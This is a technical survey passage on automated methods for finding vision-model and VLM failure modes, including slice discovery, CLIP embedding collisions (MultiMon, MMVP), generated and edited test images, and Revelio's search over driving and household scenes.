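In GH-ESD, the hypotheses seem to matter more than the trend test. Replacing the test with a simple threshold on the error rate lowered the F1 score by only 3.7% on average. On GESD, a test set of detection and segmentation errors that experts had grouped, GH-ESD produced 102 slices for detection. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 74% of them relevant to one of the experts' groups, and together they covered 90% of the groups. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, of which 36% were relevant, and covered 71% of the groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also generated GH-ESD's hypotheses, so its judgements may be biased towards their wording.

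Most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone reached a precision of 62% among the top ten results for a slice, compared with 21% for those based on the images. Using both gave the 73% reported in the previous section. GH-ESD did better on missed objects (79%) than on false detections (64%). It also did better when it worked on individual objects instead of whole images. For "faces partially hidden by objects", this raised the number of correct results in the top ten from six to eight.

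For segmentation, where a model marks the exact pixels of each object, the average over 21 groups was 80.5%. Eight groups had a perfect score, and one, surfboards lying on land, scored zero. *GH-ESD* reports no results for other methods on this task.

These percentages measure whether a description retrieves the right images, which it can do even if it gives the wrong cause of the errors. The experts defined one group as partly covered aeroplanes whose outlines the model drew too large because of the covering. GH-ESD's best description of this group was "airplanes with custom paint jobs", and nine of the top ten images it retrieved belonged to the group. For people whom the detector missed inside cars, the best description was "out of focus person", which also retrieved nine correct images out of ten. A developer who read only these descriptions might collect pictures of painted aeroplanes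 and blurred people instead of partly covered aeroplanes and people inside cars.

### When two descriptions fit the same errors

A description can fit the errors because it names their cause or something that happens to occur with the cause. Suppose a validation set contains 400 pictures of dogs. In 40 of them, the dog is on grass and photographed from above, and the model gets 30 (75%) wrong. The other 360 show dogs on other surfaces at eye level, and the model gets 18 (5%) wrong.

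Suppose "dogs on grass" and "dogs photographed from above" are both true of the same 40 images and no others, and a model gets 30 of them wrong. Both descriptions have an error rate of 75%, so contrasting the errors with correct answers doesn't help to choose between them. If a program prefers one, this probably reflects which details its captioner and encoder capture. The captions in VisDiff average 41 characters, which is enough for "a brown dog standing on green grass" but rarely leaves room for the camera angle. VisDiff would therefore probably propose "dogs on grass", even if the angle caused every error.

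The validation set can't settle the question because it has no dogs on grass at eye level and no dogs from above on another surface. New pictures of these two kinds would, provided that they are similar in other respects, such as breed, lighting and distance. The table shows the error rates to expect:

| New pictures | Grass is the cause | The angle is the cause | Only the combination causes errors |
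|---|---|---|---|
| On grass, at eye level | 75% | 5% | 5% |
| On pavement, from above | 5% | 75% | 5% |
| On grass, from above | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ten pictures of each kind would usually be enough. A model with an error rate of 75% makes at least five mistakes on ten pictures about 98% of the time, while one with an error rate of 5% does so less than 0.01% of the time. The last row is for checking that the original failure also occurs on new images. If it does, but the error rate is 5% in both of the other rows, the cause could be the combination of grass and the view from above, or a third property, such as the photographer's shadow falling on the dog. Testing pictures of dogs on grass from above, with and without a shadow, would distinguish the two.

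### Failing to see and failing to know

When a VLM answers questions, describing the pictures may not be enough, because the difficulty can lie in the question. Jain and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the skills that a question requires. A VLM lists the skills for each question, a clustering program groups similar ones, and a language model names the groups. But the questions from two of their simpler methods required about three skills on average, so a wrong answer to one of them doesn't show which skill the target model lacked.

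*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) concerns the related problem of attributing a VLM's errors to perception or to missing knowledge. For example, a VLM that names the wrong species of bird may have missed the white bar on the bird's wing, or may not have learned which species has one. A developer can test these separately by asking the VLM whether the bird in the picture has a white wing bar and then, without the picture, which species has one. If the VLM answers both correctly but still names the wrong species, it has probably failed to combine the two facts.

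## Finding inputs that an encoder cannot tell apart

Unlike slice discovery, the MultiMon method of Tong and colleagues needs no labelled images. It looks for embedding collisions in CLIP's text encoder, where two prompts with different meanings have the same vector. The target models are mostly image generators, many of which convert the prompt into CLIP vectors before generating an image. When two prompts collide, such a generator receives the same input for both and can only get both images right by luck.

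Tong and colleagues use the term "erroneous agreement" for two inputs that lead to the same output when they should not, which means at least one output is wrong. A program can find such pairs by comparing the inputs' embeddings, without determining which output is wrong or even generating the outputs. Skipping generation saves a lot of time, since some of the models they tested need over a minute per output.

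### How MultiMon works

MultiMon starts with a large collection of sentences. Tong and colleagues used the captions of the COCO images and, separately, SNLI, a collection of sentences for testing logical inference. The program computes two vectors for every sentence, one with CLIP and one with DistilRoBERTa, a text-only encoder that serves as a reference for meaning. Among all pairs of sentences (a, b), it keeps those with

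cos(ref(a), ref(b)) < 0.7

and returns the 150 with the highest CLIP similarity, because a longer list would not have fitted into the language model's prompt. The 616,767 COCO captions form about 190 billion pairs, among which the search found 2.1 million collisions. The language model therefore receives fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

The limit of 0.7 is deliberately strict. It removes near-duplicates, along with many pairs that differ in meaning. If DistilRoBERTa also gives two sentences similar vectors, the pair never reaches the language model.

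Next, Tong and colleagues gave the language model the 150 pairs and prompted it for general patterns that the embedding fails to encode. They requested differences that matter visually and patterns specific enough for someone to produce new examples from them. GPT-4's answers included "Negation" and "Temporal differences", each with a short explanation. They ran the prompt three times and merged the lists.

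Finally, a language model receives the description of one pattern and writes new pairs of sentences that should collide. GPT-4 could write 41 pairs at a time, so Tong and colleagues prompted it twice per pattern. A pair succeeds if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88, and a pattern's success rate is the share of its 82 pairs that succeed.

### Fourteen patterns in CLIP's text encoder

MultiMon found 14 patterns when GPT-4 named them, 11 with Claude v1.3 and 8 with GPT-3.5. These are ten of GPT-4's patterns, with success rates for pairs that GPT-4 also wrote:

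| Pattern | Example of a pair | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | the car is stopping / is not stopping | 100% |
| Quantifiers | a bowl with many apples / few apples | 98.7% |
| Time | a child opening a present / about to open one | 96.2% |
| Who does what | a man teaching a woman / a woman teaching a man | 91.5% |
| Presence or absence | a sky with clouds / without clouds | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | a cat on top of a car / underneath a car | 89.6% |
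| Subtle differences | a slightly annoyed person / a furious person | 86.6% |
| Numbers | two children playing soccer / four children | 72.0% |
| Intensity | light rain / a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
| Action or state | a car driving down the road / parked beside it | 41.5% |

The other four were near synonyms (65.9%); the subject's identity, such as man or woman (62.2%); attributes such as colour (35.3%); and homonyms (1.2%). The average over all 14 was 71%. Tong and colleagues write that 12 patterns succeeded at least half the time, but their detailed results show 11.

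Earlier benchmarks had already shown some of these weaknesses, such as that CLIP often ignores word order. GPT-4 might therefore have listed them from memory, so Tong and colleagues also ran the prompt without the 150 scraped pairs. GPT-4 then named only two of the 14 patterns, homonyms and subtle differences. Their success rates were 4.9% and 53.7%, an average of 29.3%, compared with 43.9% for the same two patterns with the pairs. Comparing 29.3% with 71% would exaggerate the benefit of the pairs, because homonyms did badly in both cases. The drop from 14 patterns to two is better evidence that GPT-4 relied on the pairs.

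A success rate also depends on which language model writes the new pairs. Given GPT-4's description of the quantifier pattern, GPT-4 wrote colliding pairs 98.7% of the time, Claude 65.8% and GPT-3.5 0%. When Claude and GPT-4 worked from the same description of the homonym pattern, Claude succeeded 51.1% of the time and GPT-4 1.2%. A low rate can therefore mean either that CLIP handles the pattern well or that the language model wrote unsuitable pairs.

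The patterns found also depend on the corpus. Differences in time came up only with COCO, and differences in number only with SNLI. A pattern's absence from the list doesn't show that CLIP encodes it correctly.

### Steering the search towards one application

A developer of self-driving cars may not care whether CLIP distinguishes a curious cat from a scared one, so Tong and colleagues tried two ways of restricting the search. In one, GPT-3.5 checks during the scraping step whether the difference between two sentences is important for self-driving, and the program keeps only the pairs that pass. MultiMon then found five patterns. Four had success rates above 95%, including one about spatial relations, such as following a truck closely or at a safe distance. The fifth, about differences between objects, such as a pedestrian and a cyclist crossing the street, had a success rate of 41%.

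The other way is to keep the 14 patterns unchanged and add an instruction to write the new pairs about self-driving. GPT-4 wrote pairs such as "Autonomous vehicle approaching a stop sign" and "Autonomous vehicle ignoring a stop sign", and 74.6% of all pairs succeeded. The method also works for subjects the corpus doesn't contain. For Pokémon Go, a game released after both corpora, the success rate was 66.9%.

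GPT-3.5 judged 98.5% of the new pairs from the restricted scraping to be relevant to self-driving. But it had already used almost the same question to select the scraped pairs, so this figure mainly shows that the new pairs resemble the scraped ones. A difference can also be relevant to driving without being visible. For example, "The car is turning left" and "The car will turn left" could both describe the same photograph.

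### When agreement is not an error

The argument from erroneous agreement is valid under two conditions. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x, and R(x) the set of outputs that would be right for x. Then at least one output is wrong if

f(a) = f(b)  and  R(a) ∩ R(b) = ∅

In words, the two inputs produce the same output, and no output is right for both. MultiMon uses high CLIP similarity as a proxy for the first condition and, when scraping, low reference similarity as a proxy for the second.

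A generator can produce different outputs from similar embeddings. A cosine similarity of 0.88 corresponds to an angle of 28 degrees, and 0.95 to 18 degrees. Suppose two vectors of length 1 agree in every coordinate except one, which is 0.16 for "a table with many cups" and −0.16 for "a table with a few cups". Their cosine similarity is 0.95, yet a generator that has learned to use this coordinate can easily distinguish them. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that a generator could in principle exploit such small differences. They chose the threshold of 0.88 because the share of wrong pictures jumped there in a sample they labelled by hand, to about 65%, so a "success" makes an error likely but not certain.

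Two sentences can also differ in meaning and still fit the same picture. A photograph of a couple at the altar could illustrate both "A couple getting married" and "A couple who are about to get married". This also depends on the kind of output, since a wind turbine at rest and one in motion may look identical in a photograph but not in a video. Developers often want near synonyms to have similar vectors, so some of the 65.9% is probably correct behaviour.

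The success rate can't reveal these problems because it reuses the criterion from the scraping step. MultiMon selects pairs for their high CLIP similarity and then scores each description by the CLIP similarity of new pairs. A language model that wrote only synonyms could get a perfect score without causing any wrong pictures.

Tong and colleagues therefore also checked the pictures. They took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline that differs only in giving the language model random pairs of COCO captions instead of collisions. For each pair, one of four generators (three versions of Stable Diffusion, and Midjourney 5.1) drew a picture for each sentence. Two of the researchers, who did not know which method the pair came from, then compared each picture with both sentences and chose the one it matched, or "neither". A pair counted as a failure if they chose the wrong sentence or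 "neither" for at least one of its pictures. This happened for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of the baseline's.

This result doesn't depend on CLIP similarity, so it answers the objection that the success rate is circular. The researchers marked about 9% of MultiMon's pairs as visually identical, meaning that both sentences fit the same picture. For these pairs, they could only guess which sentence a picture belonged to, and a wrong guess would look like a generator error. But even if all nine are among the 80 failures, the remaining 71 are still more than three times the baseline.

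The labelling is weaker evidence about individual patterns, since 100 pairs spread evenly over 14 patterns would give only about seven pairs each. A pair fails if even one of its pictures is wrong, so the share of wrong pictures could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Many of the same sentences also caused errors in generators with other text encoders, so CLIP's collisions may not be the only cause.

### CLIP-blind pairs of images

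The same argument applies to VLMs, whose language model receives only the visual encoder's output. If two pictures have the same encoding, the VLM has no basis for answering a question about them differently. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) searches for pairs of pictures that look different but have similar CLIP encodings. It measures visual difference with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. A pair is "CLIP-blind" if its cosine similarity is above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2. The pictures come from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a large web collection.

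People then found a visual detail that differed between the pictures in each pair and wrote a question about it with two possible answers, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. Both pictures in a pair have the same question but different correct answers, which removes the problem of sentences that fit the same picture.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures. Guessing gives an expected score of 25%. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures is right about exactly one of them and scores 0%, although it answers half the questions correctly. A model that can't distinguish the pictures should therefore score well below 25%.

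In late 2023, GPT-4V scored 38.7%. Apart from GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, every model that Tong, Liu and colleagues tested scored below 25%. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM that uses CLIP, scored 24.7%, and its predecessor LLaVA scored 6.0% at the same image resolution. Four volunteers answered an average of 95.7% of the individual questions correctly, so on average they must have answered both questions correctly in at least 91% of the pairs.

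These scores are out of date, since developers replaced the models long ago. Researchers still use the benchmark for newer VLMs, for example in *ESC* (2026), which is about VLMs correcting their own answers, and in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026).

Tong, Liu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4V's errors came from the wording of the options. Swapping the two options changed its score to 40.3%, and replacing the letters (a) and (b) with numbers changed it to 37.3%. They conclude that the visual encoder is at fault, not the language model. However, these tests only show that the order and labelling of the options didn't cause most of the errors. The language model could still have handled the visual information badly.

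### The visual patterns

To find out what the pairs had in common, Tong, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options, without the pictures, and it named nine patterns. The patterns therefore summarise the differences people chose to ask about, and may leave out those that are harder to put into a question. Unlike in MultiMon, no language model then wrote new examples to test whether the patterns hold.

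Instead, Tong, Liu and colleagues built a second test for encoders alone, with 15 pairs of pictures for each pattern. The encoder has to match both pictures in a pair to the correct one of two short descriptions. They tested ten encoders of the CLIP type:

| Pattern | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | Best of ten encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Presence of a specific feature | 13.3% | 26.7% |
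| State, such as wet or dry ground | 20.0% | 73.3% |
| Number of objects | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Position relative to other objects | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Physical structure | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Text in the picture | 6.7% | 26.7% |
| Viewpoint of the camera | 13.3% | 53.3% |

Tong, Liu and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and more training data help with only two patterns, state and colour. The largest encoder, with five billion parameters, averaged 33.3%, while one with less than a fifth as many averaged 37.8%. Higher resolution didn't help much either, and it lowered the top-scoring encoder's average from 39.3% to 34.8%.

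Differences between the encoders' scores call for some caution. The search for CLIP-blind pairs used OpenAI's ViT-L/14, so that encoder's low scores are partly a result of how the pairs were chosen. The other encoders were not used in the selection. The number of pairs is also small. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out that a single pair changes a pattern's score by 6.67 points and advises against interpreting these scores individually. It reports averages of 12.6% and 17.8% for two OpenAI encoders, which correspond to 17 and 24 of the 135 pairs.

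### Whether the encoder causes the VLM's errors

If collisions in CLIP cause the errors of VLMs, the VLMs should do worst on the patterns that CLIP handles worst. Tong, Liu and colleagues compared CLIP's scores on the nine patterns with the VLMs' and found a correlation of 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP. But the correlation was also 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, and Google has not published the details of their encoders. Some patterns may simply be hard for most encoders. For GPT-4V, the correlation was 0.31. With only nine patterns, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. GPT-4V's does not, and most of the others are not far above that threshold.

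A high CLIP similarity isn't necessarily a mistake, either. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) argues that two images with opposite labels can share enough other content to be justifiably similar. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) even uses an average CLIP similarity of 0.95 as evidence that the two images in a test pair look alike, although they differ in a detail that changes the answer. CLIP-blind pairs are less likely to be justifiably similar because their DINOv2 similarity is low, but DINOv2 may react to differences that are irrelevant to the question.

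The search also compares less information than the VLM receives. CLIP's similarity score uses a single vector for the whole picture, whereas LLaVA passes at least 256 visual tokens per picture to its language model. A detail missing from the vector can still be present in the tokens. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) examines this difference between CLIP and VLMs that share its vision encoder.

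The rise from 6.0% for LLaVA to 24.7% for LLaVA-1.5 shows that LLaVA-1.5 gives different answers to the two pictures more often. But it could reach 24.7% by guessing, so the scores don't show whether the encoder causes the failures. Adding DINOv2 as a second encoder raised both models' scores, which suggests that the encoder is at least part of the problem.

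## Testing combinations of attributes with generated or simulated images

Image generators were MultiMon's target models, but they can also produce test images for other models. A tester can write "an orange minivan in front of a snowy forest", generate a few dozen images from this description and count how many the target model gets wrong. Choosing which descriptions to test is the hard part, because each additional attribute multiplies the number of possible descriptions. A program can take descriptions from the target model's earlier mistakes, work through a list of attributes, or search for the combinations that cause the most errors.

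### Descriptions taken from earlier mistakes

Wiles and colleagues found the flies on flowers with a pipeline that generates pictures from a plain prompt for one class, captions the ones the classifier gets wrong, and tests the captions on new pictures. It follows up only bad mistakes, where the classifier's three best guesses include neither the right label nor a closely related one. It can also group these misclassified pictures by wrong label and appearance, then combine the caption sentences that best fit each group into one description.

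For crayfish, the pipeline found that adding "it is in a net" raised the failure rate of a ResNet-50 from 0.93% to 6.31%. The model mislabelled crayfish as "chainlink fence" about 3,700 times more often, with the rate rising from 0.00047% to 1.73%. For Persian cats, a green background raised the failure rate from 0.11% to 0.64%. It also made the label "snow leopard" 14 times more likely, though only about three in 100,000 images received that label.

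Wiles and colleagues list 36 other confusions. The descriptions made them 2 to 2,264 times more frequent, but large multiples often come from tiny baselines. The classifier made the specific mistake on more than 10% of the new pictures in only nine of the 36 cases. In one of those nine, it mistook jeeps parked in snow for snowplows 18% of the time, compared with 0.3% for jeeps in general.

To check that the failures didn't depend on one generator, they repeated two of the tests with DALL·E 2, using 30 pictures per prompt. The classifier labelled nine of the flies on flowers "bee" but none of the ordinary flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets "chainlink fence" but none of the ordinary crayfish.

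The evidence from real photographs is weaker. For each of the 36 confusions, Wiles and colleagues downloaded about 100 search results for the plain prompt and 100 for the longer description, then tested five ResNet-50s on them. Six confusions also occurred on the photographs. For example, the classifiers labelled 1.1% of robins and 10.3% of flying robins "hummingbird". The other 30 never occurred with either prompt, which the researchers attribute to having too few photographs. That explanation is plausible for rare mistakes, but the original classifier mistook white, fluffy feather boas for Maltese dogs in 42% of generated pictures. At that rate, 100 photographs should produce about 40 such mistakes. Either the search returned photographs that didn't match the description, or this failure depends on something in the generated pictures.

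The pipeline can also miss failures because it only follows up mistakes on pictures that the plain prompt produces. Wiles and colleagues manually tested the classifier on pictures of Persian cats walking in snow, and it failed on 8.15% of them, about 13 times the rate for the green background that the pipeline had found. The pipeline was unlikely to propose snow because few of the cats generated from the plain prompt were in snow.

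### Covering a list of attributes evenly

Metzen and colleagues developed PromptAttack, which ensures that unusual combinations of attributes appear in the generated pictures. It inserts values from an expert's list of attributes into a sentence such as "An image of a [colour] [type] car with a [background] background". They generated 40,000 pictures of cars this way and another 40,000 from the prompt "An image of a car", then used CLIP to estimate how often each of 100 combinations of colour, background and type occurred. Every combination made up at least 0.5% of the pictures generated with the template, while at least one made up less than 0.01% of those generated with the plain prompt.

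However, a full list of combinations quickly becomes too long to test. PromptAttack therefore uses combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering that selects a smaller set in which every pair of attribute values (or every group of three) occurs at least once.

The cars make a small example. Five colours, five backgrounds and four types give 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 full combinations. The table covers every pair of values with 25 cars, one per cell:

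| | Forest | Desert | City | Mountain | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | van | SUV | sedan | convertible | van |
| White | SUV | sedan | convertible | SUV | van |
| Red | sedan | convertible | sedan | van | SUV |
| Green | convertible | convertible | van | SUV | sedan |
| Blue | van | van | SUV | sedan | convertible |

Every colour occurs with every background, and each of the four car types occurs with every colour and every background. These 25 cars are the smallest set that covers every pair, because there are 25 pairs of colour and background. At 16 pictures per car, the tester needs 400 pictures instead of the 1,600 needed for all 100 combinations. If the target model fails on all vans in the city, the pictures of the green van in the city will reveal the failure. But if it fails only on red vans in the city, the test will miss the failure, because the only red car in the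 city is a sedan.

Metzen and colleagues therefore covered every group of three values when they tested ImageNet classifiers on minivans. They varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 full combinations. PromptAttack needed only 1,230 of these, which took about 20,000 pictures instead of 300,000. It ranked the combinations by the classifier's median probability for "minivan" over 16 pictures. A few pictures that don't match the prompt have little effect on the median.

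One combination it found was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, labelled 30% of 1,000 such pictures "snowplow". Metzen and colleagues started from a plain rear view and changed one attribute at a time. Making the minivan small or orange, or putting it in front of a forest, caused no such mistakes, and snowy weather caused them in 3% of pictures. The researchers suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing.

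Another classifier, ResNet50, labelled 17% of images of large green minivans in front of a house during lightning as "police van". In a separate test on images of people, most subgroups caused no problems, but one classifier labelled up to 25% of images of old African men with long hair as "ape". A larger version of that classifier did so for 3%.

VGG16 labelled 25% of the generated orange minivans "snowplow", while ConvNeXt-B gave that label to only 1% of the same pictures, so most of the pictures must show recognisable minivans. But when Metzen and colleagues collected 16 matching real photographs from the web, ConvNeXt-B labelled six of them "snowplow" and VGG16 eight. The real photographs confirm the failure but not the large difference between the classifiers. A tester who relied on the generated pictures would have wrongly concluded that ConvNeXt-B rarely made this error.

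### Changing one attribute of a real photograph

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, start with a real, labelled photograph and change one thing in it. This allows a direct comparison between two pictures that should otherwise be the same. Their method has five steps:

1. A captioner describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the medium (for example, from a photograph to a painting).
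3. A filter discards changes that affect the correct label or hardly alter the meaning.
4. An image generator edits the photograph to match the new caption.
5. The program runs the target model on both versions and measures how far its accuracy drops for each kind of change.

For the second step, Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 600 examples of edited captions and fine-tuned a small language model, LLaMA-7B, on them. The fine-tuned model then produced about 35,000 edits for ImageNet captions, and around 40% of these changed the background.

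The fourth step is difficult because changing one word in a prompt can give a completely different picture. The method first works out the noise from which the generator would have produced the original photograph. It then generates the picture again from that noise with the new caption, reusing parts of the original computation to keep the layout. To check the result, it compares the change in the picture with the change in the caption. If E is the CLIP embedding, x and x′ are the two pictures, and c and c′ the two captions, it computes

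cos( E(x′) − E(x), E(c′) − E(c) )

A value near 1 means the picture changed in the way the caption did. The program tries several editing strengths and uses this measure to choose among them.

In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly recognised a dog sled, but its answer on edited versions of the image depended heavily on the dogs' breed. Prabhu and colleagues also report that a range of ImageNet models consistently lost accuracy on the edited images.

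Such pairs help separate a cause from something that merely occurs with it. In the earlier example, the dogs on grass were also photographed from above, so a tester could replace the grass and keep the angle, provided that the editor changes nothing else. But LANCE changes one thing at a time, so it would probably miss the failure with the small orange minivan in the snowy forest, where each change had little effect on its own.

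### Searching for combinations that cause failures

In combinatorial testing, the tests are set before the model gives any answers. Revelio, a method by Chaudhary and colleagues, instead uses each result to choose the next combination. ICML 2026 lists their work as *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models*.

Revelio describes a picture with a scene graph, in which nodes stand for objects, edges for relations between them, and attributes for properties such as distance. A concept is a small piece of such a graph, such as "cyclist", which consists of a cyclist node and an edge that places it in front of the car. Other concepts modify the existing scene, for instance by moving the cyclist further away or making it rain. The tester defines the concepts, and Revelio looks for sets of concepts on which the target model usually fails.

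The 30 concepts for driving include pedestrians, barriers, traffic lights, six kinds of weather and two simulated towns. They can be combined into about a billion sets, many of which describe impossible scenes. Allowing at most one kind of weather and one town already reduces the number to about 88 million.

To test a set of concepts C, the CARLA driving simulator creates m random scenes that each contain all of them. The VLM receives an image of each scene, is told that it is driving at 15 miles per hour, and has to choose between an emergency stop, slowing down and continuing. The estimated failure rate, f(C), is the share of wrong answers.

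Chaudhary and colleagues used m = 5 and called a set a failure mode if at least three of the five answers were wrong (f(C) ≥ 60%). With a budget of 1,000 answers, they could test only 200 sets per model.

#### Beam search

The first of Revelio's two search methods, beam search, starts with single concepts and keeps the best five. It then adds every compatible concept to each of these, tests the resulting pairs, keeps the best five again, and continues up to sets of five concepts or until the budget runs out. If it judged sets only by their failure rate, it might keep five versions of the same failure. It therefore fills the five places one at a time, each time choosing the set with the highest value of

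V(C) = f(C) − λ · max J(C, C′)

where C′ runs over the sets already chosen at this level and λ controls the strength of the penalty. J is the Jaccard similarity, the number of concepts that two sets share divided by the number of different concepts in both together.

For example, suppose the search has chosen {far barrier, clouds} and λ is 1. {Far barrier, fog} has a failure rate of 80% but shares one of three concepts with the chosen set, so its value is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. {Debris, cyclist} has a failure rate of 60% and no overlap, so its value is 0.60 and the search picks it next.

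Beam search can miss failures because it builds only on sets of concepts that already do badly. If two concepts are harmless separately but cause failures together, it may discard both before trying the pair.

#### Gaussian-process search

The second method can choose any combination of concepts to test. It uses half the budget for beam search and fits a Gaussian process to the results. The Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates the failure rate of every combination, including untested ones, and the uncertainty of each estimate. It represents a combination as 30 zeros and ones and measures the similarity of two combinations by the number of concepts they share.

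Revelio chooses the next set by Thompson sampling. It draws a random function from the Gaussian process, favoring functions that fit the results so far, and tests a set for which that function predicts a high failure rate. It then refits the Gaussian process with the new result included. This method often picks sets with a high expected failure rate, but it sometimes picks sets whose failure rate is very uncertain.

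With this measure of similarity, the Gaussian process amounts to a linear model that predicts a failure rate by adding up one contribution per concept. It therefore can't represent a combination of concepts that causes more failures than their separate contributions add up to, although Chaudhary and colleagues write that the model should capture complex, non-linear effects. Still, for Gemini 3 Flash on driving, it found failure modes in 10.5% of the tested sets, compared with 5.5% for a more flexible alternative. The alternative may have done worse because two hundred sets are too few to learn how concepts interact, or because single concepts cause most of the failures.

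### What Revelio found in driving scenes

The table shows the share of the 200 tested sets that counted as failure modes in driving scenes:

| Target model | Random choice | Beam search | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, low thinking | 1.0% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium thinking | 1.5% | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.0% | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 60.5% |
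| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.0% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 27.5% | 42.0% | 52.5% |

Chaudhary and colleagues report that guided search finds, on average, three to five times more failure modes than random choice. In driving, the ratio ranges from about 1.3 to 16. It is highest for the models with the fewest failures, where random choice finds almost none. Guided search made less difference for Claude Haiku, where random choice found 76 failure modes and the Gaussian process found 121.

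Most of the driving failures also recurred in new pictures. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues tested the ten worst sets from each method on 20 scenes per set. Average failure rates were 94% to 100% for sets from the Gaussian process, 74% to 100% for sets from beam search, and 49% to 88% for sets chosen at random.

In one failure mode, Qwen3-VL advised continuing at a green light although a dumpster blocked the lane. In another, Claude Sonnet called for an emergency stop because of a distant barrier in fog. Fixed rules determined the correct answers; for example, an obstacle in the lane overrides a green light. Chaudhary and colleagues checked the rules in simulation, where a car that continued towards an obstacle within 25 metres always hit it, because it was never made to brake later. But an object 15 to 25 metres away is two to four seconds ahead at this speed, so a real system that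 queried the VLM again every second could still react. Continuing is therefore a less serious mistake at that distance than when the obstacle is directly in front of the car.

There are also fewer separate faults than failure modes, as with HiBug2's slices. For Gemini with medium thinking, the first five failure modes listed for the Gaussian process all contain distant debris in the same simulated town. Four of them only add another concept, such as a green light or clear weather. A developer would probably treat all five as one problem.

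Chaudhary and colleagues also tested whether the VLMs had seen the relevant objects by asking them to judge true or false statements, such as "A cyclist is directly ahead", in the same prompt as the driving question. Gemini with medium thinking judged 98% of the statements about nearby obstructions correctly, but chose the wrong action in 27% of the scenes that contained one. It also chose the wrong action in 27% of the scenes at an intersection, where it judged only 21% of the statements correctly. Failing to see the object may therefore be the main problem at intersections, but not with obstructions. These scenes also contained other concepts, so the figures don't show that the obstruction or intersection caused the mistake.

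### How concepts interact

If two concepts A and B caused failures independently, the failure rate for scenes with both should be

F(A) + F(B) − F(A)F(B)

where F is the average failure rate of the sets that contain the concept. For Gemini with medium thinking, this formula predicts a failure rate of 49% for a distant barrier under a cloudy sky, but the actual rate was 65%. For a nearby obstruction together with a traffic cone, it predicts 40%, but the actual rate was only 6%. The cone may have made the obstruction easier to interpret as a hazard. These comparisons come from four and seven sets of concepts, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

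If further tests confirm such effects, a tester can't infer the failure rate of a combination from those of its individual attributes. A model may fail on an obstruction but do well when a cone is next to it, so a program shouldn't automatically label a combination as a failure because it contains a smaller one on which the model fails.

### Less reliable results for indoor scenes

The second application was a household robot that has to recognise dangers to children. Its 33 concepts include tipped glasses, open scissors and covered electrical outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated the scenes from descriptions of the concepts, without a simulator. The VLM then answered a question such as whether there was a risk of cuts.

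Some answers overlooked a danger, as when Claude Sonnet denied that liquid was spilling from a tipped glass. Others reported a danger that wasn't there, as when Claude Haiku warned of an electric shock from a covered outlet. Random choice found failure modes in at most 1.5% of the tested sets. Beam search found them in 2% to 13% and the Gaussian process in 0.5% to 5.5%, whereas for driving the Gaussian process had found more than beam search. For Gemini with low thinking, the Gaussian process found fewer than random choice did.

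Many indoor failure modes disappeared on new pictures. When Chaudhary and colleagues retested the ten worst sets on 20 pictures each, the average failure rate was between 27% and 75% for the Gaussian process and between 2% and 52% for beam search. The 2% was for Claude Sonnet, although all those sets had counted as failure modes in the first test. That test used only five pictures per set, so chance could have played a large part, especially since the search picks the worst results out of 200.

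Two of the researchers also examined 200 indoor pictures by hand and found 21 wrong answers. They blamed four on pictures that didn't show what the prompt described. In another seven, the correct answer was debatable, for example because the outlet cover was hard to see. So about half of the apparent errors were not clearly the VLM's fault. The driving scenes avoid much of this problem because the simulator places every object.

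### Searching for the failures of image generators

Structured search can also test the image generators themselves. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines 758 things, such as "dog", with 437 attributes, such as "jumping". It arranges the combinations in a tree, where the first level contains only the thing and each of the next two levels adds an attribute. This gives about 7.4 million prompts. For each prompt tested, the target model generates 25 pictures, and a VLM, Qwen2-VL-72B, chooses the words that best fit each picture from a list of alternatives. The prompt counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of these choices match it.

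To save time, the program skips every extension of a prompt that has failed. If a generator can't draw a dog, the program doesn't need to test a jumping dog. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reduces the third level to 4.2% of its full size. The program also trains a small model to predict which of the remaining prompts will fail and tests those first, which finds failures about twice as fast.

Skipping is safe only if extra attributes make a prompt harder. Chen and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as "a red strawberry" being easier to draw than "a strawberry", but consider them rare. Skipping would be riskier for the VLMs in Revelio, where a traffic cone seemed to prevent failures.

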